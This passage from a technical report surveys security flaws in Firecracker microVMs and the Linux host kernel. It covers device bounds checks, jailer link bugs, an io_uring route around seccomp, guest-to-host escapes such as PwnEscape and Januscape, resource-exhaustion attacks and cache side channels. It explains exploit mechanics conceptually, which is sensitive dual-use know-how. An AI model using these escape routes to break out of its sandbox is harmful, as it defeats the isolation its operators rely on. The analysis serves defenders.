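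Firecracker can emulate more than five devices. Besides the random-number source and the memory devices mentioned earlier, it can emulate a balloon, which lets the host take back unused memory from a guest. In March 2026, Firecracker 1.15.0 added the VMClock device, which supports safety features for snapshots (saved copies of a running virtual machine). Operators choose which optional devices a guest gets, so a guest with only a disk and a network card can reach much less code than a guest with every device.

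### How a virtio queue works

The serial console and the keyboard are simple enough to work through a few registers, which are small numbered locations that the guest reads and writes. The disk, network card and virtual socket use virtio queues. A queue is in the guest's own memory, which Firecracker can also read and write. It consists of a table of descriptors, a list of waiting requests and a list of finished ones. A read from the disk goes through these steps:

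1. The guest fills in a chain of descriptors. Each one gives the address and length of a buffer, records whether the device may write to it, and can point to the next descriptor. A disk read needs a buffer for the request itself, one for the data and one for a status code.
2. The guest adds the number of the first descriptor to the waiting list and writes to a register that alerts Firecracker.
3. Firecracker follows the chain and checks it.
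4. Firecracker reads the data from the host file that serves as the disk and copies it into the guest's buffer.
5. Firecracker adds the chain to the finished list and sends the guest an interrupt.

Firecracker cannot trust anything the guest wrote in the first two steps. It must check that each descriptor's number falls within the table and that the chain ends instead of looping. It must also check where each buffer starts and ends, to ensure that the whole buffer lies within guest memory. These checks are easy to get slightly wrong, and older Firecracker release notes list a fix for an off-by-one error in the disk device's check on descriptor addresses.

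The guest can change its memory while Firecracker is working. If Firecracker checked a length in shared memory and later read it again, the guest could change it between the two reads. The safe method is to copy the descriptor once, then check and use the copy.

The VMM must also check the queue itself. Before the guest can send requests, its driver sets up the device through registers. The driver agrees with the device on which features to use, sets the size and address of each queue, and then marks the device as ready, which activates it. A VMM can save time by checking the size and address once, at activation, instead of at every request, but this is safe only if the guest cannot change them afterwards.

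### How Rust code can write out of bounds

In the same launch post, AWS credited Rust with preventing buffer overflows. This is true of ordinary Rust code, which checks each array access as Go does.

The Rust compiler's checks do not fully cover Firecracker's access to guest memory, which is a large block within the process's own memory. When a descriptor gives a buffer's address, Firecracker converts it into a position in the block and reads or writes there. The guest supplies the address while the program runs, so the compiler can't check whether it is valid. The code therefore reads and writes through raw pointers, which Rust permits only in sections marked "unsafe". The programmer has to write the bounds check in those sections, and if the check is wrong, the program writes to the wrong place just as a C program would.

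No VMM can avoid unsafe code entirely. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that software that works with hardware must eventually use raw memory pointers. Rust still helps because it confines unsafe code to marked sections that reviewers can find. But a mistake in safe code can also cause a memory error if an unsafe section relies on a value the safe code calculated.

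Firecracker's first published memory flaw, CVE-2019-18960, was a faulty bounds check of this kind. Andrei (2019) explained for the project's maintainers in *CVE-2019-18960* that versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 checked the virtual socket's descriptors incorrectly. A malicious guest could read and write the Firecracker process's data directly after the end of a region of guest memory. It could read up to 64 kilobytes. The limit on writes depended on a host kernel setting for network buffers, and Andrei expected it to be between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes.

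Usually this would only crash the process, but Andrei could not rule out code execution. The flaw affected only guests with a virtual socket that both the guest and the host were actively using. The maintainers fixed it in versions 0.18.1 and 0.19.1.

Nearly three years later, Valentina Palmiotti and colleagues at Grapl tried to exploit the flaw. Solar Designer (2022), in *Re: CVE-2019-18960*, reported that their attempts ran into guard pages, stretches of memory that crash a program if it touches them. An attacker who writes past the end of guest memory hits a guard page before reaching anything useful. The researchers could not identify where some of these pages came from. Solar Designer suggested finding out whether they appear reliably on every platform, and hardening Firecracker if they do not. The result is encouraging but does not prove that the flaw is unexploitable, because guard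 pages of unknown origin may be missing on other machines.

NVD's *CVE-2019-18960 Detail* describes an attack over the network that needs no privileges, which gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. This conflicts with the maintainers' account, in which the attacker is a guest on the same machine. As with gVisor's shared-memory flaw, Firecracker's highest recorded score is for a flaw that nobody has used to run code on a host.

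### Queue registers changed after activation

The second memory flaw is CVE-2026-5747. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a guest could change a queue's configuration registers after the device was active, when they should have been fixed, and this led to an out-of-bounds write. An attacker needs root in the guest to exploit the flaw, and might then crash the Firecracker process or, under extra conditions, execute code on the host.

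The advisory does not explain how the changed registers lead to the bad write, but a QEMU bug report, *CWE-787 / CWE-125*, describes a similar fault. There, the guest sets up a queue of 256 entries, and QEMU allocates enough memory to track that many. The guest then raises the size to 1,024. QEMU uses the new size to find its place in the old allocation, so it can read, and possibly write, past the end. OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) classes the Firecracker flaw as both an out-of-bounds write and a division by zero. The division by zero would make sense if the guest could set a queue's size to zero, since software commonly divides by the size to find its place in a queue.

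Whether an installation is exposed depends first on its transport, the method by which a guest finds and configures its devices. Firecracker's older transport, MMIO, places each device's registers at agreed memory addresses, while its newer one emulates PCI, the standard way of connecting devices inside a computer.

| | MMIO | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| When Firecracker uses it | By default | Only if the operator turns it on at start-up |
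| Exposure to CVE-2026-5747 | None | Versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3, and 1.15.0 |
| Processors | Not applicable | 64-bit Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Fix | None needed | 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |

Operators who cannot upgrade can switch back to MMIO, though AWS warns that this may slow input and output.

MMIO was safe because it already enforced the order of the set-up steps. According to its release notes, Firecracker 1.15.1 makes PCI do the same. PCI now rejects changes to a queue unless the guest and Firecracker have agreed on features and the device is not yet active, and it blocks a second set-up after a failed reset. So Firecracker's developers had written the right check years earlier but left it out when they added PCI as a second way to reach the same devices. Kata had a similar problem when its new Rust runtime started virtiofsd without the usual protections.

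AWS says code execution requires extra conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or specific snapshot configurations. The operator normally supplies the guest kernel, so a service that lets customers bring their own is at greater risk. The snapshot condition is harder to judge because AWS does not specify the configurations. Services that run AI agents' code often save and resume sandboxes to start them quickly. If they also turned on PCI, they should assume that the flaw could have led to code execution.

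An attacker who succeeded would control the Firecracker process. This is code execution on the host, as AWS says, but in a properly configured installation the jailer's restrictions would still apply, and the attacker would need another flaw to escape fully. OSV lists a severity of 8.7 out of 10, which already accounts for the attack's complexity and its need for root in the guest.

AWS stated that the flaw affected none of its services. This matters for the overall risk because AWS Lambda alone runs more than 15 trillion function calls a month on Firecracker. Other companies also run Firecracker, some in modified form, and AWS asked the developers of modified versions to add the fix themselves. The Firecracker version in Kata's release is too old to have this flaw. GCVE (2026) records no exploitation.

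AWS credited Anthropic with reporting the flaw. On the day of the advisory, 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic announced that their Claude Mythos Preview model had found a memory-corruption bug in a VMM written in a memory-safe language. The bug let a malicious guest write out of bounds in the host process's memory. The model could not produce a working exploit, but the researchers thought the bug might conceivably form part of a longer attack. They did not name the VMM because its developers had not yet released a patch. The description and timing fit CVE-2026-5747 but do not establish that it is the same bug.

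Some operators could easily have missed the importance of the update. The release notes for Firecracker 1.15.1 name the CVE, but those for 1.14.4, which contains the same fix, mention only the new set-up order. The PCI code is also likely to see more use because Firecracker 1.16.0, released in June 2026, added early support for attaching and removing PCI disks, network cards and persistent memory while a guest runs. Operators who want this feature have to turn on the PCI transport, which had the flaw.

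### Denial of service

The two flaws from 2020 threaten availability, and neither needs hostile code in the guest. *CVE-2020-16843* (Iorga, 2020) describes a network card that could freeze under heavy incoming traffic if a queue on the host and a queue in the guest were full at the same time. The card then stopped receiving packets and could not recover, which cut off a guest that had no other network connection. Anyone able to flood the guest with traffic might have caused this, though it was difficult over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, because TCP slows down when a connection becomes congested. The damage stayed within one virtual machine. The flaw affected versions 0.20.0, 0.21.0 and 0.21.1, and the maintainers fixed it in 0.20.1 and 0.21.2.

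Firecracker passes text from its standard input to the guest's serial console, and a flaw tracked as CVE-2020-27174 let it store waiting text without any limit. According to Iordache (2020), in *CVE-2020-27174*, a person who sent text quickly enough could make the process use more and more memory. If the operator had set no memory limit, other virtual machines on the host might then have been unable to get memory. The attacker needed access to the console's input, which an operator might offer customers for typing commands. Output from the guest could not trigger the problem. The maintainers fixed it in versions 0.21.3 and 0.22.1.

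| Flaw | Where the attacker starts | What the attacker gains | How it was shown | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-18960 | Guest with an active virtual socket | A crash, with code execution in the Firecracker process not ruled out | Advisory, then an incomplete laboratory attempt | 0.18.1 and 0.19.1 |
| CVE-2020-16843 | The network | A frozen network card in one guest | Advisory | 0.20.1 and 0.21.2 |
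| CVE-2020-27174 | Console input | Heavy memory use on the host | Advisory | 0.21.3 and 0.22.1 |
| CVE-2026-1386 | Local user on the host | Overwritten host files | Advisory | 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-5747 | Root in the guest, with PCI on | A crash, possibly code execution in the Firecracker process | Advisory | 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |

The developers have fixed other faults without listing a CVE for them, including three in the April 2026 release notes. In one, a guest's request for random numbers could make Firecracker allocate more host memory than the guest had provided for the answer. Firecracker now limits each request to 64 kilobytes. In another, a guest could briefly stall Firecracker by supplying an oversized buffer for the balloon device's statistics, if the operator had turned those on.

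The third fault may be more serious. When the host removed memory from a running guest, the guest could in some cases keep access to memory that Firecracker considered free. The notes contain no report of a data leak, and the consequences would depend on whether anything else used that memory. Since a guest may be hostile, this fault deserved at least as much explanation as the frozen network card.

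Amazon assigns the CVE numbers for Firecracker, just as Google's rules determine which gVisor flaws get one. Like the older CVE-2020-27174, the random-number fault let somebody use up host memory, and a guest could trigger it directly. The total of five CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes the developers have made in code that guests can reach.

The total also leaves out software that Firecracker depends on. Firecracker shares some Rust libraries, known as rust-vmm, with other VMMs, and Fedora (2024) updated its Firecracker package because of a flaw in those libraries, CVE-2023-50711. Fedora also warned that its package lacks some of the official release's security features and is not ready for production without additional sandboxing. Flaws in KVM count as Linux flaws, and *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* likewise treats KVM as separate from Firecracker.

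### What the jailer sets up and drops

If a guest takes over the Firecracker process, the jailer's restrictions are the next barrier. Besides the set-up described earlier, the jailer makes the unprivileged user the owner of the jail directory and the device files. It limits the process to 2,048 open files by default and can cap the size of files the process creates. It then replaces itself with Firecracker, so no running jailer is left for a guest to attack.

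Some of the protections are optional. According to a copy of its documentation, Firecracker's jailer joins a separate network namespace only if the operator names one, and creates a separate process namespace only on request. Without them, a compromised process could more easily use the host's network or see the host's other processes. Andrei's account of what would contain an attacker in 2019 assumed the recommended production set-up, with both namespaces, the seccomp filter and processor limits. An operator who runs Firecracker without the jailer has far less protection against the two memory flaws.

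Another option is to run Firecracker in the background with its standard input disconnected. This would also have blocked CVE-2020-27174, but it leaves no interactive console.

### Links in the jail directory

CVE-2026-1386, the jailer flaw mentioned at the start, involves the same problem as Kata's runtime, a program working as root in a directory that someone else can change. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1386 Detail*, a local user who could write to a directory created in advance could plant a symbolic link there before the jailer copied Firecracker into it. The jailer followed the link and, if it ran as root, overwrote the host file it pointed to.

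The attacker could choose which file to overwrite, but probably not its new contents, because the jailer was copying the Firecracker binary. Such an overwrite is enough to disable a host, but would be harder to use for running the attacker's own code. NVD lists a severity of 6.0 out of 10, with high harm to the integrity and availability of other systems and none to confidentiality.

AWS advises operators who cannot upgrade to give only a trusted user access to the jail directory. Version 1.15.0 later tightened the copying step further, so that the jailer refuses both symbolic links and hard links at the destination. (A hard link is a second name for an existing file.)

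A related mistake remained elsewhere in the jailer. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026), a security researcher's blog post from September, describes a fix that applies only to aarch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. On those machines, the jailer copies processor information into files in the jail so that Firecracker can read it. Before the fix, the jailer wrote each file and then, in a separate step, gave it to the unprivileged user. Both steps followed links, and neither checked that the file was the intended one.

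Someone who could swap the file for a link at the right moment might have redirected the write or the change of owner to another file on the host. A change of owner can be worse than an overwrite, because the new owner can then choose the contents. The flaw affected only Arm builds of the jailer, because builds for other processors leave out this code. antiTree did not find the flaw very interesting in itself because an attack would depend on so many conditions. The June notes for version 1.16.0 do not list the fix, so operators of Arm machines should check that their build contains it.

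Both flaws appear to require an attacker who is already on the host, unless an operator reuses a jail directory. In that case, a guest that had taken over one Firecracker process could try to leave a link in the directory for the next jailer, which runs as root, to follow. No advisory describes such an attack, but using a new directory for each virtual machine prevents it.

### What a captured Firecracker process could do

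antiTree used the Arm flaw to ask a broader question: if an attacker controls the Firecracker process, how much do the jailer and the seccomp filter really prevent? On paper, the filter should stop the process from creating links, because it blocks the system call for that. antiTree concluded that the filter is not effective at this, because it permits io_uring.

io_uring is a Linux feature that lets a program put many requests in a shared queue for the kernel to carry out. The program needs only a few system calls to set up and run the queue, and the seccomp filter does not see the individual requests inside. A captured Firecracker process could therefore have the kernel perform file operations that the filter would block if the process asked for them directly.

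Firecracker permits io_uring to support a faster disk mode, which handles several requests without waiting for each to finish. Version 1.0.0 introduced the mode about four years ago, and the developers still label it a preview. Most users run the default mode, so they don't benefit from the permission. antiTree guessed that AWS might use the faster mode, but had no inside knowledge.

A process that gets past the filter still runs as an unprivileged user confined to one directory, because the kernel applies its normal permission checks to requests in the queue. antiTree found no way to break out of the jail. The bypass does give an attacker a wider choice of kernel operations, which matters if one of them contains a bug or if a privileged program later trusts a file in the jail.

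Linux can also restrict io_uring from within, and Firecracker uses these restrictions. antiTree thought they did not protect against this type of attack, but had not examined them in depth.

Like ioctl, io_uring is a reason not to rank sandboxes by how many system calls they permit.

antiTree's suggested remedy is to remove io_uring from the permitted calls. Operators who use the default disk mode can already do this by supplying their own filter, though they then have to maintain it as Firecracker changes. A stricter filter would reduce what a captured process can ask of the host kernel, but it has no effect on a guest that reaches the kernel without capturing Firecracker first. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, researchers used a bug in the host kernel to break out of a Firecracker guest in November 2026.

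## Bugs in the host's Linux kernel that bypass a microVM

That breakout used PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the host kernel's networking code. The attacker needed no bug in Firecracker, and the hostile packets reached the host through system calls that Firecracker's seccomp filter has to allow. A microVM has its own kernel but still relies heavily on the host's kernel to run, so a guest can try to attack the host's kernel directly. Researchers published at least five flaws of this kind in 2026.

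### What the host kernel does for a guest

KVM maintains the tables that confine a guest to its own memory, handles many of the events that interrupt the guest, and usually emulates the interrupt controller, which alerts a processor when something needs attention. Much of this happens without the VMM, so even a bug-free VMM cannot check it.

Firecracker passes a guest's packets to a TAP device, a virtual network card on the host. The host kernel can then filter and route them like packets from a separate machine. Vercel, a cloud company that runs customers' and AI agents' code in Firecracker, describes isolation as having two parts, the microVM and the network controls on the host. The network controls are necessary because untrusted code that can contact any machine is dangerous even if it can't escape its virtual machine. But they also make the host kernel do more processing on packets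 that a hostile guest has written.

The host kernel caches recently used parts of the guest's disk file in memory. It must also charge the processor time and memory for this work to the right cgroup, or one guest can use up resources meant for others.

Every product built on this code shares its flaws. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of five products, found clear architectural differences between microVMs, user-space kernels and containers, but not between products of the same type. Switching between Firecracker services is therefore unlikely to avoid a host kernel bug, though some providers may install the fix sooner.

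### How a packet header changed after the host had checked it

Network packets carry a checksum, a number calculated from their contents that lets the receiver detect errors. Computers often leave this calculation to the network card. Until the checksum is ready, Linux stores with the packet the positions where the calculation starts and where the result belongs. A guest's network card is emulated, so the guest supplies these positions along with the packet, and the host kernel may have to finish the checksum itself.

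Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found that a guest could misuse this note. Yibelo points out in *PwnEscape* that the note both describes the packet and determines where the kernel will later write.

*PwnEscape* (2026), from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, describes an attack in which the guest sends a packet with a valid header and metadata that gives the wrong location for the checksum. The host kernel checks the 20-byte header and accepts it. Later, when the kernel splits the packet into fragments, it finishes the checksum and writes it over the first byte of the header, which records the header's length. This changes the recorded length from 20 bytes to 60. The kernel then uses the new length without checking it again, and reads up to 32 bytes of memory from outside the packet's buffer.

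The host kernel itself made the change, so the safe method for virtio queues, copying a request before checking it, would not have helped. Checking the note on arrival may not be enough either. A packet can arrive with local-network headers in front of the IPv4 header, and the kernel later skips them. Yibelo explains that a position far enough from the start of the whole packet can still fall inside the IPv4 header.

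Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, first announced the discovery as a flaw in KVM, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Yibelo also calls it a KVM escape, but is referring to the boundary the attack crossed, not the faulty code. Operators therefore cannot fix PwnEscape by patching KVM, and OpenNET expects that attackers could adapt it to other hypervisors and isolation methods that use Linux's standard network stack.

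The automated summary in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) dates the flaw to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. Yibelo's team found it within three days of taking up a public challenge from Vercel. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reasoning about the source code, while people directed the research and tested the results.

### Live leaks, laboratory escapes

Vercel confirmed in a post that the memory leak worked on its production sandboxes, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Each packet could leak about 32 bytes of host memory, and the guest could repeat the attack for as long as it could send packets. The sandboxes ran in Firecracker on bare-metal Amazon servers. Yibelo found no mistakes in Vercel's configuration and considered it more secure than the industry norm.

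Vercel also said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. The leak might still have exposed such data, because a host kernel's memory can contain packets and file contents that belong to other guests. An attacker would probably have had little control over which 32 bytes each attempt returned, but could have repeated the leak to collect more.

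Researchers crashed and took over a host only on their own machines, set up to match Vercel's. Two packets were enough to crash a host and every sandbox on it. Yibelo also used the flaw to gain root on a host from inside a guest, which makes PwnEscape a full escape in the laboratory. Yibelo stressed that this was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment".

Testing the crash on servers that customers were using would have been irresponsible, so the lack of a live demonstration is weak evidence that Vercel was safe from it. It is less clear whether the root exploit would have worked there, because such exploits often depend on the exact kernel build and the contents of memory, and both differ between a live server and a test machine.

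Vercel concluded that a flaw in this layer of Linux threatens shared infrastructure across providers. According to Yibelo, Vercel did its own research into the flaw and notified other affected sandbox and hypervisor providers.

### From a guest into its own Firecracker process

The November attack, described in Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape*, continued this work on a Firecracker host. It started from the access to parts of the host's memory that PwnEscape had provided. The guest used that access to find the Firecracker process that managed it and to alter the saved state of one of the process's threads while it waited for KVM to return control. When the thread resumed, it made a call the attacker had chosen.

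The guest then undid its temporary changes. Firecracker kept running and the virtual machine remained reachable, so an operator who watched only for crashes would have missed the attack.

Yibelo reports code execution as root on the host, although a properly jailed Firecracker process would not normally have root privileges. Firecracker may have been running as root in this test, or the attacker may also have escalated privileges.

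The jailer offers less protection against a host kernel bug than against a flaw in Firecracker's own devices, because it relies on the host kernel to enforce all its restrictions and cannot contain an attacker who controls that kernel. The kernel records each process's user, visible directories and system call filter in its own memory, and an attacker who can change that memory at will can probably change those records too.

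### The first kernel fix

Michael Tsirkin, a developer at Red Hat, wrote the fix. Before finishing a checksum, the kernel now checks at five places in the networking code that the note does not point into the IPv4 header. Tsirkin wrote that bad checksum data can "cause a bunch of mischief", as quoted in Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability*.

The same description calls the change a defence-in-depth measure. Linux should not let such packets in, but according to the text that Intruder reproduces, a more complete check on arrival needed more work. A host with only the first fix still accepts malformed packets and relies on later checks to make them harmless. This should block the published attack, but it would not protect any other code that relies on the note without one of the new checks.

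Yibelo believes that PwnEscape is a new class of attack on Linux networking. Yibelo is assessing their own discovery, but the fix is unfinished, so operators have reason to take the claim seriously and to watch for a second update.

The flaw has to be fixed in the host's kernel, so updating Firecracker, Kata or the guest's kernel does not help. Customers who rent a sandbox have to rely on the provider to apply the fix. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) offered patched kernels for testing on 16 October, a day after the flaw became public. Guyot's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (2026) reported that hosting companies had begun restarting servers by 19 October. A restart interrupts every sandbox on the machine unless the provider can move them first.

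The kernel's maintainers gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks when it covered the disclosure.

### Who else can supply the checksum note

Kata guests also send packets through an emulated network card, so Kata was probably exposed too, although it does not appear in the published demonstrations. A program in a Kata container would usually need an extra step, because it does not control the guest kernel, which normally writes the checksum note. In many Firecracker sandboxes, by contrast, the user has root from the start.

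An ordinary container has no emulated network card. When a program inside it sends data through a normal socket, the host kernel builds the packet and writes the note itself, so the program cannot directly falsify it. A container with the privilege to send raw packets may have more influence. OpenNET's headline lists containers among the barriers the flaw can bypass, but the public demonstrations used virtual machines.

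In gVisor, the Sentry builds the packets, so a hostile program does not normally control the note. An attacker who has taken over the Sentry might be able to attack the host's networking code this way, depending on how the Sentry's network link handles checksums. There appears to be no public test of this on gVisor.

For this flaw, a virtual machine gave hostile code a more direct route to the host than an ordinary container normally would. An emulated network card accepts inputs that Linux does not offer to ordinary programs, and the host did not validate one of them.

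### Januscape and virtual machines inside virtual machines

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), which became public in July 2026, is a flaw in KVM itself. It involves nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machine.

The processor can translate addresses through two sets of page tables, the guest's and the host's, but a nested guest adds a third. KVM therefore combines two of the three sets in software, using older code called the shadow MMU.

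KVM keeps a tracking page for each of these combined tables and reuses an existing one where it can. According to The Hacker News (2026), KVM looked for a page with the right address but did not check its type. Pages of different types can share an address, so KVM could reuse the wrong one and corrupt its own records. gVisor had a similar bug in 2018, when it reused the memory of an old page table at a different level.

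Usually the host kernel detected the inconsistency and shut down, which stopped every guest on the machine. In a rarer case, KVM wrote to memory it had already freed. The attacker could choose where this write landed but not its value, which could still be enough to run code on the host. The faulty code dated from 2010. The fix adds one condition, so that KVM reuses a page only if both the address and the type match.

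Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, published a demonstration that crashes the host and withheld one that runs code on the host as root. Kim had used the exploit in kvmCTF, Google's reward programme for attacks on KVM in a controlled setting. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google paid $250,000, the programme's maximum for a full escape, which is good evidence that the unpublished exploit works. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* listed no known attacks at the time.

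To exploit Januscape, an attacker needs root in a guest, and the host must expose nested virtualization to that guest. The bug affects Intel and AMD processors but not Arm. Ubuntu told users that the fix belongs in the host's kernel, as with PwnEscape. Operators who could not update immediately could turn off nested virtualization.

### Whether Firecracker and Kata were within reach

The public accounts of Januscape do not mention Firecracker or Kata. But exploiting the flaw does not rely on any VMM, so a guest running under either could in principle reach it where nested virtualization was available.

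A guest can use nested virtualization only if the host's KVM module allows it and the VMM offers the guest the processor feature it requires. QEMU can pass on all the features of the host's processor, so a Kata guest started this way may receive nesting too. Operators of Kata or Firecracker should therefore check whether their guests have it. Most sandboxed code doesn't need to start virtual machines, so turning nesting off usually has little effect.

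Operators sometimes run Kata or Firecracker inside a rented virtual machine, making the sandbox a second virtual machine within it. The cloud provider has to allow this nesting. Kim explains in *Zapscape* that exploiting a related flaw requires kernel privileges in the outer virtual machine. Hostile code in the sandbox would therefore have to break out into the rented machine before it could attack the provider's host in this way. The customer already has those privileges, so the provider still has to worry about a hostile customer.

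In Kata, a program in a container would first have to become root in the guest. Kim suggests using a separate Linux privilege-escalation bug to do this.

### More flaws in the same part of KVM

Kim also discovered Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), another error in the shadow MMU, which occurs in the code that reclaims its pages. Kim's public demonstration gains root on an emulated AMD host. It would need changes to work in a real cloud, though Kim does not consider them difficult.

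The largest leak on a live service came from CVE-2026-99312. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found that KVM could stop a nested guest without correctly restoring the outer guest's memory tables. The processor then kept using a table in memory that the kernel had freed. Once the kernel reused that memory, the guest could supply its own table entries, which could refer to any memory on the host.

The researchers gained access to about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory from a virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). At 32 bytes per packet, PwnEscape's live leak would have needed about four billion packets to return that much. The researchers opened DigitalOcean's memory only for reading and tested writing on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes in the running kernel.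 They did not demonstrate code execution on DigitalOcean's host, but an attacker who can write to kernel memory is close to executing code.

Red Hat gave this flaw a preliminary score of 5.6 out of 10, assuming it could only cause denial of service. The DigitalOcean test contradicts that assumption, and the kernel team's score of 8.8 fits the evidence better. The flaw came from an incomplete 2022 security fix for another nested virtualization bug.

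All three flaws require root in a guest and nested virtualization:

| Flaw | In Linux since | Processors | How it was shown | Fix in Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | 2010 | Intel and AMD | Laboratory, with a public crash demonstration and an unpublished root exploit | 19 June 2026 |
| Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | 2020 | AMD, and Intel in some configurations | Laboratory, with public code that gains root on an emulated host | 21 July 2026 |
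| CVE-2026-99312 | 2022 | AMD | Memory read on a live service, kernel memory changed in a laboratory | 2 November 2026 |

Many of the cloud providers in the Terra survey were safe from CVE-2026-99312 because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD machines. This setting affected exposure more than the choice of VMM did.

On Arm hosts, Kim's ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) exploits a race in the interrupt controller that KVM emulates, and was the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on 64-bit Arm. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes, on the grounds that a host kernel may contain a flaw that a guest cannot reach because its VMM never provides the device involved. This favours Firecracker's short device list, but a short list gives no protection when the flaw is in something every guest needs, such as a network connection.

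### When KVM flaws reach containers and gVisor

A program in an ordinary container normally has no access to KVM, so it cannot trigger any of these flaws. An operator can undo that protection by sharing KVM's device file with the container. On some distributions, including Red Hat's, every local user can open this file. Kim notes that such a user could exploit Januscape or Zapscape to become root without starting inside a virtual machine.

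gVisor's default mechanism, Systrap, does not use KVM. With the KVM mechanism, the Sentry has the device open, but the program it serves cannot use the device to start a virtual machine. An attacker would first have to take over the Sentry, for instance through CVE-2026-95702. The attacker would then be in a position similar to a local user's, which Kim says makes the Zapscape exploit easier and more stable. The Sentry's seccomp filter might still block some of the necessary calls.

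Other Linux bugs threaten containers more than microVMs. One is Copy Fail, a 2026 flaw in the interface through which programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions. It let a program change the page cache, the kernel's copies of file contents in memory. Containers on one host share that cache, so one customer might have altered files that another was using. E2B, a company that sells Firecracker sandboxes, said its service was not affected because each Firecracker guest has its own kernel and page cache, and because E2B had left the faulty feature out of its guest kernel.

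E2B has a commercial interest in this comparison, but its reasoning is sound. gVisor should also block this route, because the attack has to create a special kind of socket and the Sentry's filter normally prevents the Sentry from creating sockets on the host.

A hostile guest in a microVM can attack only the host kernel code that serves virtual machines. This is much less code than a hostile program in an ordinary container can reach through its permitted system calls, but it includes parts that ordinary programs never use.

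### Making the host do the work

A guest can also harm other guests on the same host without corrupting memory, by making the host do resource-intensive work for it. *Attacks are Forwarded* (Xiao et al., USENIX Security 2023) calls this operation forwarding. An action in the guest leads a host component to make system calls or run kernel functions, and the guest can influence which ones run and how often.

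Xiao and colleagues divided microVM-based containers into three layers by function and described a way to attack each. They designed eight attacks against Kata and Firecracker-based containers and tested them on local machines, AWS and Alibaba Cloud. The attacks reduced a victim container's I/O performance by up to 93.4% and its CPU performance by up to 75.0%. Some could crash the host. The researchers also found a potential route to higher privileges, but did not demonstrate a complete escape.

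A guest can exceed its share of the host's resources because a cgroup limits only the processes that an operator places in it, and the kernel does some work in its own threads outside the guest's cgroup. For example, KVM emulates a timer on Intel and AMD machines, and a guest that sets it to fire very often can keep a host kernel thread busy. Firecracker's guide for production hosts recommends moving that thread into the guest's cgroup and limiting how often the timer can fire.

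Xiao reported a related flaw, CVE-2022-0358, in which virtiofsd kept group memberships that it should have dropped, so a guest could create files in the shared directory with the wrong group. QEMU's developers fixed it in early 2022. The flaw could affect Kata with virtio-fs but not Firecracker.

No single patch can remove operation forwarding, because the host has to perform operations for its guests. Operators can limit each guest's disk and network traffic and count helper threads towards the guest's quota. Ordinary containers have the same weakness, but more directly, because their programs call the host kernel themselves. gVisor handles many calls itself, but its file and network operations still use the host kernel, so it needs similar limits.

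## Side channels and shared state that leak data across the boundary

PwnEscape leaked the host's memory because of a mistake in Linux. Data can also leak between sandboxes even when every program works as designed, because sandboxes on one machine share its processor and sometimes its memory. A side channel can let an attacker infer a secret, such as a password or an encryption key, from effects such as timing or processor frequency. It is not an escape, because it does not let the attacker run code on the host.

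### A secret in the cache

A processor reads its cache, a small store of recently used data, much faster than it reads main memory. Two sandboxes on the same processor compete for space in this cache.

Suppose a program in sandbox A encrypts a message with the help of a 16-row table, and a secret number from 0 to 15 decides which row it reads. Each row goes into a different section of the cache. A hostile program in sandbox B cannot read A's memory, but it can still learn the number:

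1. B reads enough of its own data to fill all 16 sections.
2. A encrypts its message and reads row 11. To make room for that row, the processor removes some of B's data from section 11.
3. B reads its own data again and times each read. Fifteen sections take, say, 40 processor cycles each. Section 11 takes 200, because some of B's data has to come from main memory.

B now knows that the number is 11. B used only its own memory, so neither gVisor nor a virtual machine had a forbidden action to block. Real measurements are noisy, so attackers have to repeat them many times, but the attack can still work in practice. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that used the cache to recover 2,048-bit RSA keys from other customers on Amazon's cloud.

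### Guesses that leave traces

Programmers can defend against this attack by making a program read memory in the same pattern whatever the secret is. Speculative execution weakens that defence. A fast processor guesses the results of some checks before they finish, continues based on those guesses, and cancels the work if a guess was wrong.

When a processor cancels work it did on a wrong guess, it does not restore the cache. If a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it, the processor may guess that the check will pass, read a secret beyond the end of the array, and use that secret to choose the address of its next read. The program never receives the result, but that last read has changed one section of the cache, and an attacker can find out which.

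In a Spectre attack, the attacker influences the processor's predictions so that the victim's own code leaks data. Microarchitectural data sampling (MDS) attacks pick up data from any program as it passes through small buffers inside a processor core. Both are easier with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two threads on one core at once, because a hostile guest can then share the core's buffers and predictors with its victim.

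### What leaked between Firecracker guests in 2023

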